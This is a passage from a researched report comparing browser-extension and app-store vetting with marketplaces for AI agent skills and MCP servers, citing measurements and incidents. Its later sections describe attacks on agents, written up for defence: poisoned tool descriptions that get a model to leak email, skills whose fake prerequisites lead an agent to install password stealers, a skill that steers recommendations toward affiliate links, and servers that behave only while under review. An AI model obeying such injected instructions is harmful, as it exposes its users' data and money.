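Google and Apple were offering strangers' software to the public long before AI agents existed, and neither leaves users to judge it alone. Both curate their stores, deciding what to list by reviewing software before publication, after it or both. An agent add-on most closely resembles a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a browser to do things like block advertisements or check grammar. Like an add-on, an extension is usually free, comes from someone the user has never met and works alongside the user's email and bank pages. Researchers have measured extension stores and app stores for more than a decade, so there is good evidence on what reviewers catch and how much users contribute.

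### How stores and users divide the judgment

*It's not Easy* (2025), a study of automated detection, explains that a new extension must pass Google's vetting before it appears in the Chrome Web Store. The user then sees a list of permissions, such as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", and must accept them all or go without the extension. Chrome installs later versions automatically and asks again only when a new version needs permissions that call for a further warning, so a user's single decision at installation can cover many later changes to the software. Google takes an extension down if it later decides, after its own checks or a complaint, that the extension is harmful.

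Apple reviews iPhone apps before listing them. Google now does the same for Google Play, but it did not in 2011, when Felt and colleagues found that few people read Android's permission list. iOS and Android both ask users for sensitive permissions, such as access to location and the camera, while the app is in use. Android also allows sideloading, or installing apps from outside an official store, but the user has to turn it on.

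According to *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), Android checks only that an app update is signed with the same key as the old version. This stops an impostor from replacing someone's banking app, but it doesn't protect users if the real publisher sells the signing key or has it stolen.

### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Google's own engineers reported the most favourable measurement. In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) described WebEval, a system for finding malicious extensions in the store. Over three years they detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions developers submitted. They put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

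A reviewer that good would do far better than the user in the earlier worked example, who rejected 40% of malicious add-ons and 10% of good ones. Suppose that 10% of submissions are malicious and that the store rejects 96.5% of those and no good ones. About 0.39% of the extensions it accepts are malicious, so someone who installs 20 of them at random has a 7.5% chance of getting at least one bad one. Without the store's review, the user choosing from the same submissions would have a 76% chance after installing 20.

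But people don't choose extensions at random; they favor popular ones. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1% of the total, escaped immediate detection by Google, yet they infected more than 50 million Chrome users, an average of over half a million each. The 96.5% figure also excludes malware that nobody ever found.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied daily copies of the store's listings, which a third-party service called ChromeStats has collected since July 2020. Between then and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware, about 4% of those recorded, and another 15,404 for breaking its policies. The extensions with malware had 280 million users in total, though this counts a person once for each such extension they had. Malicious extensions also tended to be more popular. A quarter had over 5,000 users, while three-quarters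 of harmless extensions had no more than 220.

On average, 380 days passed between a malicious extension's last update and its removal. The worst case, TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013, and Google found malware in it in June 2022. Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because an extension might have been harmful before its last update too. But the figures could be too high in some cases, because older extensions could download code from elsewhere and so could have turned harmful long after their last update.

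The 380 days and the 25 minutes in Google's study describe different groups of extensions, so they need not conflict. ChromeStats checks the store once a day, so it would seldom have recorded an extension that Google removed within the hour. Hsu and colleagues were therefore mostly measuring malware that Google had failed to catch quickly. The studies also cover different periods, and Google's review may have got worse in between. Most likely, review stops a lot of malware almost at once, but whatever gets past it can stay in the store for a year or more.

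Stores have an advantage over users because they can compare thousands of listings. Hsu and colleagues found that a developer with one malicious extension had published almost five on average, and that 30 developers had published over 100 each. Google had removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions for malware, yet 434 others by the same developer were still in the store in May 2023. Nine screenshot tools had the same main script, and Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues conclude that Google was not comparing code between extensions. A user looking at one of the remaining six could not have known that Google had removed the other three.

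Review seems to do much less about honest mistakes. At least 78 of the 184 extensions in which an earlier study found exploitable flaws were still in the store and unfixed two years after the researchers disclosed the flaws. As far as Hsu and colleagues know, Google's review can't detect such flaws.

### What users had to go on

Users rate harmful browser extensions about as highly as harmless ones, which suggests that they can't recognise the harm even after using an extension for a while. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 5 out of 5 for harmless ones and 4.997 for malware. Some of the ratings may be fake, but Hsu and colleagues doubt that this was widespread, since about half of the malicious extensions had no ratings. Removing extensions after complaints is therefore a weak safeguard, because users who can't tell that anything is wrong have no reason to complain.

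The permission list is a little more informative. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, such as access to cookies or stored data, while harmless ones requested one. But the broadest request, for access to every website, was the most common website permission among harmless extensions and was not among the ten most common for malicious ones. Malicious extensions tended to list Google's addresses individually. Hsu and colleagues suggest that their developers were avoiding the closer review that Google gives to broad requests, although one large family of near-identical extensions may account for much of the pattern. A cautious user who refused every extension that requested access to all websites would mostly refuse harmless ones.

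*Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested such access. The researchers also surveyed 353 people who used extensions, most of them young and well educated. Of these, 54% thought an extension could read a user's passwords and store them on an outside server. But only 41 people said an ad blocker could read passwords, while 142 said it couldn't and the rest didn't know. (The paper gives the 41 as 9%, but 41 of 353 is 12%.) About 85% of the participants used an ad blocker. Participants seem to have judged what an extension could do by what it was for. Someone who reasons this way would also expect a weather server to have access only to weather data.

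Kariryaa and colleagues then showed each participant the permission dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and asked again what the extension could do. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average score rose from 1.69 to 2.05. People who saw Safari's dialogue scored lowest, at 1.29, although it was the only one that mentioned passwords. This may be because Safari's text is about reading information, while four of the five scored scenarios involved changing or blocking something. The small overall gain may also exaggerate what people learned. Every scenario was technically possible, so people who merely became suspicious and answered "yes" throughout would have got full marks.

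Participants in a study by Kariryaa and colleagues trusted extension developers almost as much as browser makers (2.87 against 3.17 out of 5). The researchers speculate that people extend their trust in the browser to whatever its store distributes. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of Google's vetting, likewise notes that many users inherently trust the store's catalogue. This trust is mostly justified, but it makes users unlikely to catch problems that reviewers miss.

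### Trusted extensions that turned harmful

A popular extension often earns its developer nothing, but access to its users is valuable. Krebs on Security (2021) described how Infatica, a company in Singapore, paid developers to quietly include its code in their extensions. Infatica then rented out access to more than 10 million browsers so its clients could hide their internet addresses behind other people's. A developer who accepts such an offer, or sells the extension outright, gives someone else access to users who installed it when it was harmless.

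An attacker can also take over an extension that people already use. In December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that sells protection against data leaks, received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and threatened to remove the company's extension. The employee followed the link in the email and approved a permission request from an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". The approval let the attacker publish a new version of Cyberhaven's extension that stole login data from customers' browsers. This version passed Google's review and reached customers automatically on Christmas Day. By Cyberhaven's account, its security team noticed late that day and removed the malicious version within an hour.

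About 400,000 people used the extension, and none of them had a decision to make at any point in the attack. The only person who did was an employee of a security company, who approved a permission prompt that looked routine.

In July 2026, Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installs, after researchers found that it could harvest data. It had been sending the domains that people visited to an outside server, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*. In June, Antipov (2026), in *Значок Featured не спас* ("The Featured badge didn't help"), reported on an extension that Google was promoting with its "Featured" badge. Researchers had found a disguised, dormant mechanism for running other people's code remotely. A reviewer who tested the extension while the mechanism was dormant would have seen it behave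 normally.

In August, researchers at the security company Socket identified 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension that delivered malicious code, including a program that empties cryptocurrency wallets (Zanki, 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*). TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* puts the number of people affected at 80,000.

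The extensions in a larger case were much harder to notice. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026), also from Socket, reported 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that captured people's searches and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. The extensions sent the searches through servers that their operators controlled (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*). Users still got search results, so they had little reason to suspect that anyone was recording their queries. Socket sells tools for detecting such software, so it has an interest in publicising these cases, but they fit the pattern that Hsu and colleagues found independently.

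Good ratings do little to protect users from a harmful update, because reviewers gave them to an earlier version. When Google was considering making extension reviews easier to find, Vargas (2026) pointed out in *Chrome wants more extension reviews, but good ratings won’t keep malware out* that strong ratings can hide harm introduced by a later update.

Turning off automatic updates would not solve the problem, because updates also fix flaws. Almost 60% of the extensions in the store in February 2023 had never received an update, and nearly a third used a code library with a known flaw. Hsu and colleagues recommend vetting updates as well as first submissions. This is sensible, but Google's review did not stop the malicious Cyberhaven update.

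### Where unwanted Android apps came from

Measurements of a single store can't show whether people would be safer elsewhere. Kotzias and colleagues compared the ways apps reach Android phones, using a security company's records from 12 million devices between June and September 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. By this definition, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app during the four months.

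| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers (mostly manual installs) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

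Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted apps among the large sources but accounted for two-thirds of unwanted installs, because people get most of their apps there. If 1,000 of every 100,000 installs were unwanted (totals invented for illustration), Google Play would account for 87,200 of the installs and 675 of the unwanted ones, a rate of about 0.8%. Other app stores would account for 5,700 installs and 104 unwanted ones, a rate of 1.8%. A large number of bad apps in an official store is therefore not evidence that users should go elsewhere.

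Kotzias and colleagues describe other app stores as five times riskier than Google Play, but the rates per install in the example differ by a factor of only 2.4, whatever total we assume. This is because Kotzias and colleagues count each distinct app file once, however many people installed it. The fivefold difference better reflects how well the stores filter what they offer, while 2.4 is closer to the difference in risk for a user's next install. Software from phone makers and carriers looks far worse by installs than by files, at roughly 19 times Google Play's rate per install, and users often never chose it.

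The other stores varied widely. About 0.7% of app files from Amazon's store and 0.9% from the phone maker Vivo's were unwanted, close to Google Play's 0.6%. The rates were 10.5% for Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% for Huawei's. Part of the gap could exist because honest developers prefer the official store. But developers of unwanted apps also have good reason to want to be in Google Play, because its audience is huge, so its low rate is reasonable evidence that the review works. The data are seven years old and come from one security company's customers, few of them in China, where other stores matter most.

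Google reports a much larger difference. In *Android developer verification* (March 2026), Forsythe wrote that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Forsythe directs Android app safety at Google, which profits when people use its store. The figure covers only malware, while Kotzias and colleagues also counted advertising software, so the two results can't be compared directly, though both indicate that Google Play is safer.

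The companies' annual rejection figures are less informative than they seem. Apple reported rejecting over 1.9 million of nearly 7.7 million app submissions in 2024, about a quarter, and Google reported keeping 2.36 million rule-breaking apps out of Google Play that year. Apple's total includes apps that were merely unreliable or badly made. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, a rejection count doesn't separate correct decisions from mistaken ones, and it doesn't show how many harmful apps got through.

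### Checking the developer instead of the app

In 2026 Google began to extend part of its control to apps from outside Google Play through Android developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. According to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*, Google says the aim is to confirm who the developer is, not to review what the app does.

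Google's developer verification rules for Android took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. They apply to certified devices running Android 7 or newer. Google will start the worldwide rollout in January 2027 with seven distributors, including its own store and Samsung's, and extend it to every source of apps over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google says the apps already registered make up over 99% of installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID.

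People can still install an unregistered app, but Google has made it slow. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user turns on a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the phone again to prove who they are and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. Then they restart the phone and wait 24 hours, after which they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

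Keverenge (2026) says in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that Google designed the delay against scammers who talk victims through installing a malicious app. The delay is cleverer than another warning because it doesn't require users to know anything about software, and it gives them a day away from the scammer in which they might mention the call to a friend or have second thoughts. It should do much less for someone who wants a free game and will still want it tomorrow. Once a user has chosen "indefinitely", the delay no longer protects them.

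Verifying developers' identities should mainly hinder repeat offenders. Kotzias and colleagues found one company distributing its apps through at least half a dozen developer accounts, so that it could lose some and keep the rest. Identity checks make this harder. They would not have helped Cyberhaven's customers, because the malicious update came through a genuine company's account.

### The case against gatekeepers

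A store's power to block malware also lets it block competitors, and Google's newer extension format, Manifest V3, illustrates how hard it can be to tell these uses apart. It improves security by requiring developers to put all of an extension's code in the package they submit, so the extension can't download more after review. But it also restricts how extensions can alter web traffic, and Hsu and colleagues report complaints from developers that this hampers ad blockers. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, may be entirely sincere in its security argument, but an outsider can't easily check whether a less restrictive rule would have been just as safe.

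Developer verification raises the same concern on a larger scale, because even developers who avoid Google's store will now need to register with Google. In a poll by the news site Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the new procedure for unregistered apps overkill or said it made Android less open. The site's readers are enthusiasts and chose to respond, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Google replies that experienced users can still get around the rule, and Keverenge notes that people who install apps from a computer with Android's developer tool can skip the one-day wait. Both exceptions suit people who know Android well, but they do little for the maker of a small app for the general public, since few ordinary users will wait a day to try it. Pogorelec points out that few apps will remain unregistered, but that this still matters to the developers of those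 apps.

Stores also remove software they should have kept. Nobody outside the companies can check their decisions, so it is hard to say how often this happens, but the nine screenshot tools are suggestive. If Google removed three of them because of their code, it either wrongly removed those three or wrongly kept the other six. The three may instead have broken another rule, for instance through their privacy policies. Hsu and colleagues also saw popular extensions disappear and then return, probably after their developers had corrected a violation. Developers can therefore recover from a removal, but users lose a tool they rely on in the meantime, and a volunteer may not bother to reapply.

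Slow review also delays security fixes. If Google had taken a week to review every update, Cyberhaven's customers would have waited a week for a clean version, though the company might also have noticed the malicious version before it went out. A store could speed up review of changes that only remove code or withdraw a version, and take longer over those that add new abilities. The delay hardly matters for most extensions, because their developers aren't submitting fixes anyway.

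These objections are strongest against a single compulsory gatekeeper, and the Android data suggest that users don't need one to be safe. Amazon's store came within a tenth of a percentage point of Google Play's rate. Competition alone doesn't guarantee safety, as Bazaar and Huawei's store show. People still have to choose a store, but that is far easier than judging every app, because they choose once, among a few well-known names, and outsiders can measure and publish how each store performs. A regulator could also require stores to publish the figures, which would help hold to account a gatekeeper that used security as an excuse.

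### What carries over to agent add-ons

Much of this evidence should apply to agent add-ons. Publishers have the same motives, users have the same trouble seeing what software does, and an add-on that gains a large following becomes worth buying or hijacking. A directory can act on information that individual users don't see, such as a publisher's record or code that matches something already removed. It should also review the most popular add-ons most closely and check them again whenever they change, since a few harmful add-ons that slip through can account for most of the victims.

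The comparison with browser-extension and app stores is closest when a directory distributes a skill or local MCP server as a package, because reviewers can examine exactly what users will run. The comparison fails for remote servers, because their publishers keep the code and can change it minutes after the review. Even with OpenAI's frozen snapshots, an administrator is roughly like someone reviewing an extension's permission list without seeing its code. A reviewer can test how the server behaves that day, but a server that can recognise the reviewer may behave safely only during the test.

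A malicious extension needs both permission to reach the mailbox and code that steals email, whereas a poisoned tool description needs only a sentence that gets the model to steal the email. Reviewers can read that sentence, but its effect depends on which model processes it and what else the user has connected. Matching it against known attacks is also harder than matching code. The code comparison by Hsu and colleagues could already fail if a developer renamed some variables, and an attacker can reword an English instruction endlessly.

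Permissions also offer less protection in agents than in browsers. Hsu and colleagues examined an extension called G-Eye that had the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet but was harmless because it lacked two permissions. In an agent, another add-on can supply whatever is missing, as the mailbox connector did for the poisoned weather server. A directory that reviews each add-on separately can approve both and still miss the danger of using them together.

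Directories also cannot review the content that an honest add-on will fetch. However thoroughly Google inspects a mail connector's code, a malicious calendar invitation can still arrive through it tomorrow. The useful check for such attacks happens while the agent is working, when the host can inspect what the model is about to send and to whom. A store that can examine only the package cannot make this check.

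## Marketplaces for agent add-ons: measurements and incidents

ClawHub is a public store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, change files and use the internet. The store began with few of the checks that Google and Apple had spent years adding to their app stores. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that in January 2026, a person needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish there. The attacks that followed are well documented, although there is much better evidence of what attackers published than of whom they harmed.

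### How malware reached ClawHub

At least 14 malicious skills appeared between 27 and 29 January, according to a timeline by Secure Blink. By the start of February, Koi (2026), a security company, had examined all 2,857 skills in the store and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of the fake skills were advertised as ordinary tools. About a third were supposedly for cryptocurrency, and others for summarising YouTube videos, following share prices or connecting an agent to Gmail and Google Calendar. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so their skills appeared above genuine ones.

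The skill's documentation looked professional, but it listed a helper program under "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download and run a file, and Mac users had to paste a command into Terminal. Either step installed software that stole passwords and other private data.

VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines at once. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake Yahoo Finance skill that no engine flagged. The skill contained little except instructions, so a search for harmful code in its files found almost nothing. VirusTotal concluded that "The malware is the workflow," meaning that the harm came from following the instructions.

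Anyone who followed these instructions first decided to install the skill and then decided to run the program, and the second decision gave them a real chance to stop. A layperson could adopt a simple rule of never running a program or pasting a command because an add-on says to. That would have defeated ClawHavoc, but it would also exclude many honest add-ons, since setting up a local MCP server often involves pasting a command from a web page. An agent may also carry out the "prerequisites" itself, and then the user sees at most a permission prompt.

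Three of the other six malicious skills gave users even less to notice, and users could have spotted them only by reading the code. Two searched a betting market, as promised, while hidden code gave the attacker control of the computer. The third posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, which can contain access keys, to an outside address.

### What scanning caught and missed

OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report skills. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw had VirusTotal scan every skill at publication and daily after that, using a language model that reads the instructions as well as the code. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, blocked those rated malicious, and left suspicious ones available with a warning. OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It also advised them to start with publishers they trust, which is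 as circular as the advice from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the store had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another skill hid its instructions in a file padded to 22 MB, which is more than many scanners will read. A different security company had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

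The last two skills made money from users in ways that a search for malware would miss. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher money, and the publisher could change the products at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from a new token. A user who asks the agent to recommend a savings account and gets a plausible answer has no reason to suspect the skill.

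OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that the scanning had gaps but not how large they were. Unit 42's parent company also sells Koi's product, so the Unit 42 and Koi reports don't come from independent companies.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on error rates. It reports tests of scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked only 7.4% of the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. ClawHub also uses other scanners, so 7.4% is not the whole store's detection rate. The best scanner in use at any of the stores caught 95.1% of the malicious skills but also flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Real stores may get worse results, because other researchers had constructed 643 of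 the 886 malicious skills, and scanners tended to do worse on skills from real attacks.

These false alarms are a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. If 300 of 100,000 skills were malicious, the best scanner would flag 285 of them and about 17,750 harmless ones. Only one warning in 63 would be right, so users who learned to ignore the warnings would usually be correct.

ClawHub's users already see many warnings. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, reports at least one risk for 91.4% of the store's skills and recommends against installing 45.8%. The 91.4% figure is close to the share of Android apps that showed a permission warning in 2011, when most people ignored those warnings.

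Many false alarms occur because a scanner flags access to something sensitive without checking whether the skill needs it. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent an access key back to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify their customers. A user would need to know this to dismiss the warning.

Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from 31 May. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Some disagreement is reasonable, because VirusTotal mainly looks for malware and SkillSpector looks for excessive powers. ClawHub uses a language model to weigh the results and reach a final verdict, which was "clean" for 61.9% of skills, "suspicious" for 37.8% and "malicious" for 0.3%.

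Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, say that "suspicious" means a skill needs review before anyone trusts it. One skill with this label controls Roku televisions and came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not fully disclosed the ways it could receive commands. The store therefore left the hardest cases, more than a third of its catalogue, to users, most of whom can't review them.

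A favourable label can also mislead users. In November, a malicious copy of a popular coding skill was still available on another store, skills.sh, with three security audits marked "PASS", according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

### Why the counts differ

Later counts of malicious skills range from a few hundred to several thousand. In July, the security company ESET reported more than 3,000 among roughly 900,000 skills (Expert Insights, *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, 2026). In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by Acronis, another security company. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives an earlier figure from the security company Antiy.

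| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | Koi validated each finding |
| 5 February | Antiy | At least 1,184 | Not stated | Skills traced to 12 publisher accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Over 10,700 | Continued scanning as the store grew |
| 31 May | ClawHub | 206 | 67,453 | Automated verdict on each skill's latest version |
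| July | ESET | Over 3,000 | About 900,000 | Skills from several stores |
| November | Acronis | Over 575 | Not stated | OpenClaw skills that delivered malware |

Koi found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious in early February, and ClawHub's own count put the share at 0.3% at the end of May. Some of that fall is probably real, because ClawHub had removed or blocked known malware while the store grew more than twentyfold, but the two counts measured different things. The 206 skills in ClawHub's count include tools that openly help people evade websites' defences, which may not harm the person who installs them, and the count leaves out any malware that ClawHub's review missed. Koc and colleagues say their data are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

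A user who installed five skills at random would have had about a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at the February rate, and about a 1.5% chance at the May rate. Users don't choose skills at random, and fake ratings would have made the February risk higher for those who chose by popularity.

Copies also inflate the totals. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from one collection of 703 malicious skills from real stores and had 193 left. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of ClawHub and popular skills elsewhere, counted copies under different names separately. It still reported only 76 malicious skills because it included only those that people had confirmed by hand, and its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Antiy's count may be higher than Koi's later one because of copies or skills that ClawHub had already deleted, but the published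 totals aren't enough to tell.

Even researchers don't always agree on which skills are malicious. When Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, they could confirm malicious intent in only 95. The rest included some that were careless, ambiguous or harmless.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for honest mistakes in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub had in March. Among skills whose outside software they could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flawed part in only 3% of those skills. Calling half of skills "vulnerable" would be accurate in a sense, but it would greatly exaggerate the danger from these flaws.

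### Listings, downloads and victims

Koi doesn't report how many people installed the 341 skills or how many lost anything. A malicious skill can't harm anyone until someone installs it, and ClawHavoc also depended on the user or their agent running the extra program.

Download counts are only a rough guide, because attackers can inflate them and one person can download a skill many times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a family of skills with 1.7 million downloads. Researchers at Zenity Labs found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. The headline refers to "victims", but some downloads may have happened before the skills became harmful, and others may have come from automated systems.

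There are still signs that the attacks worked on some people. The data-stealing software used in ClawHavoc rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, and Unit 42 found part of the campaign's infrastructure still active more than three months after its exposure. Attackers would have little reason to keep spending money on a scheme that earned nothing. ThreatRoundup also reports that the attacker behind the fake coding skills used a stolen access token to put malicious files into 20 real developers' projects, so at least one developer had lost a credential, though not necessarily through a skill. This evidence is too limited to estimate the number of victims.

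### Directories of MCP servers

Directories of MCP servers had shown similar weaknesses in 2025. Song and colleagues tested whether people could spot malicious servers, and also submitted a malicious server to three directories, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which together listed more than 25,000 servers in June of that year. It was a weather server with a suspicious function far down in the code, whose name differed by one letter from that of a harmless function. Its documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour.

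All three directories accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking for dangerous code would correctly have found none. It is more telling that no check acted on a plain statement of malicious purpose. The test covered one server, submitted once to each directory, and the directories' checks may have changed since.

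The directories also linked to projects on GitHub instead of hosting the code, so a publisher could change the code after the directory had accepted it. Sixteen of Song and colleagues' 20 participants thought directories should act as security gatekeepers. Badges also made most of them more trusting, so a "safe" label based on a weak check could leave such users worse off than no label.

The postmark-mcp incident of September 2025 shows how a working server can turn harmful. The server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark had not published it. Early versions worked as described, but a later update secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside account. A permission prompt would not have helped, because it would have shown only the message and recipient the agent chose, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Following OpenAI's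 advice to use the server that a service hosts itself would have protected users.

A badly designed server can also let others misuse a user's consent, even if its developer is honest. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a user gives a server access to, say, a Slack account. The server may keep that access open and carry out requests from any program that can reach it, without checking whether they came from the user's own agent. An attacker then needs no password, because the server already has permission.

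Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 MCP servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure. Only 242 servers, about 4% of those analysed, met the strict definition of authorising once and storing the result for reuse. The insecure total also includes servers that never check for authorisation and others that check inconsistently. The study left 737 servers unclassified, so the overall rate is uncertain.

A server that accepts requests from the internet is far more exposed than one that only the user's own host can contact. But the consent screen shows the user only what the server may do, not which other programs could make it do those things. Popularity doesn't help users choose a safer server either. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, 23 (35%) were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer.

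### Open and reviewed directories

Stores differ widely in what they check. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files and has no scanner, according to Yang and colleagues. ClawHub relies on automated scans. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It was designed to check that publishers control the account or web domain in a server's name and to leave code scanning to others, so a listing there is evidence of who published a server but not that the server is safe.

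Anthropic and OpenAI review add-ons before listing them in their own directories, though even Anthropic's Verified label doesn't mean an add-on has had a security audit. Yang and colleagues, Koc and colleagues, and ESET all measured open stores, so their error rates can't show how well either company's review works. The best evidence for review still comes from browser extensions and phone apps.

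Even a brief human review would probably have stopped most of ClawHavoc, because the listings themselves told people to run an unknown program. Limits on publishers might also have helped. Antiy traced the campaign's 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have slowed the attackers without anyone having to judge the code. It would not help against a server like postmark-mcp, where one harmful update was enough.

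Automated scanning is cheap enough for even the largest stores. Yang and colleagues tested a scanner called skill-vetter, which no store had adopted. With one inexpensive model, it caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. It cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so scanning four million would cost less than $5,000. But if nearly all of them were harmless, it would flag about 250,000 harmless skills, and reviewing those by hand at ten minutes each would take about 42,000 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI can avoid such a backlog by listing far fewer add-ons, but a user who wants one they don't list has to go to an open store and decide alone whether to trust it.

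## Signatures, badges and labels: what attestation proves and who reads it

An add-on from an open store can still come with an attestation, which is a verifiable statement, usually signed, about who made the software or how it was built or checked. A host can verify the attestation no matter which store supplied the copy. How much this protects the user depends on what the statement covers and whether a program acts on it or a person has to.

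### How a host checks a signature

Suppose Alice publishes a weather server that runs on the user's own computer. She first creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it.

When a version is ready, her signing program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte of the package. Changing one letter of the code produces a completely different hash. The program then combines the hash with the private key:

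signature = Sign(private key, Hash(package))

The host downloads the package, calculates the hash of its own copy and runs the matching check:

Verify(public key, Hash(downloaded copy), signature) → valid or invalid

The public key is enough to check a signature but can't produce one. The host also has to confirm that the key is Alice's, for example by checking that the same key signed the version the user already has.

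Someone may steal a private key that lasts for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how the signing service Sigstore avoids this risk. Alice signs in with an existing account, such as GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. She signs the package, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that hosts can check. Alice can also search the log for signatures someone else made in her name.

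Publishers can also sign a record of how a package was built. People may read Alice's source code on GitHub, but they install a package that a build service made from it, and someone could have added code in between. A record in the SLSA format identifies the finished package, the builder, the settings and the other software that went into it, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). A related framework, in-toto, uses signed statements about each step, so a verifier can check that the expected steps produced what the user receives (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). Docker (2025), whose software runs programs in isolated containers, now ties every MCP server it builds to a specific version of the source code.

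### What a valid result proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls Alice's key or account signed exactly these bytes. A build record also shows which source code they were built from and which service built them, if that service is honest.

This is enough to catch tampering. If an attacker breaks into the download site and adds a few lines to the weather server to steal saved passwords, the hash changes. The attacker can't sign the new hash as Alice, so the host refuses the package without the user having to notice anything.

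But suppose Alice sells the project, and the buyer releases a version that stores every location it receives, then sells the list. The buyer now has the key, so the signature is valid. The build record is also accurate, since it identifies the new source code, but the check doesn't cover what that code does.

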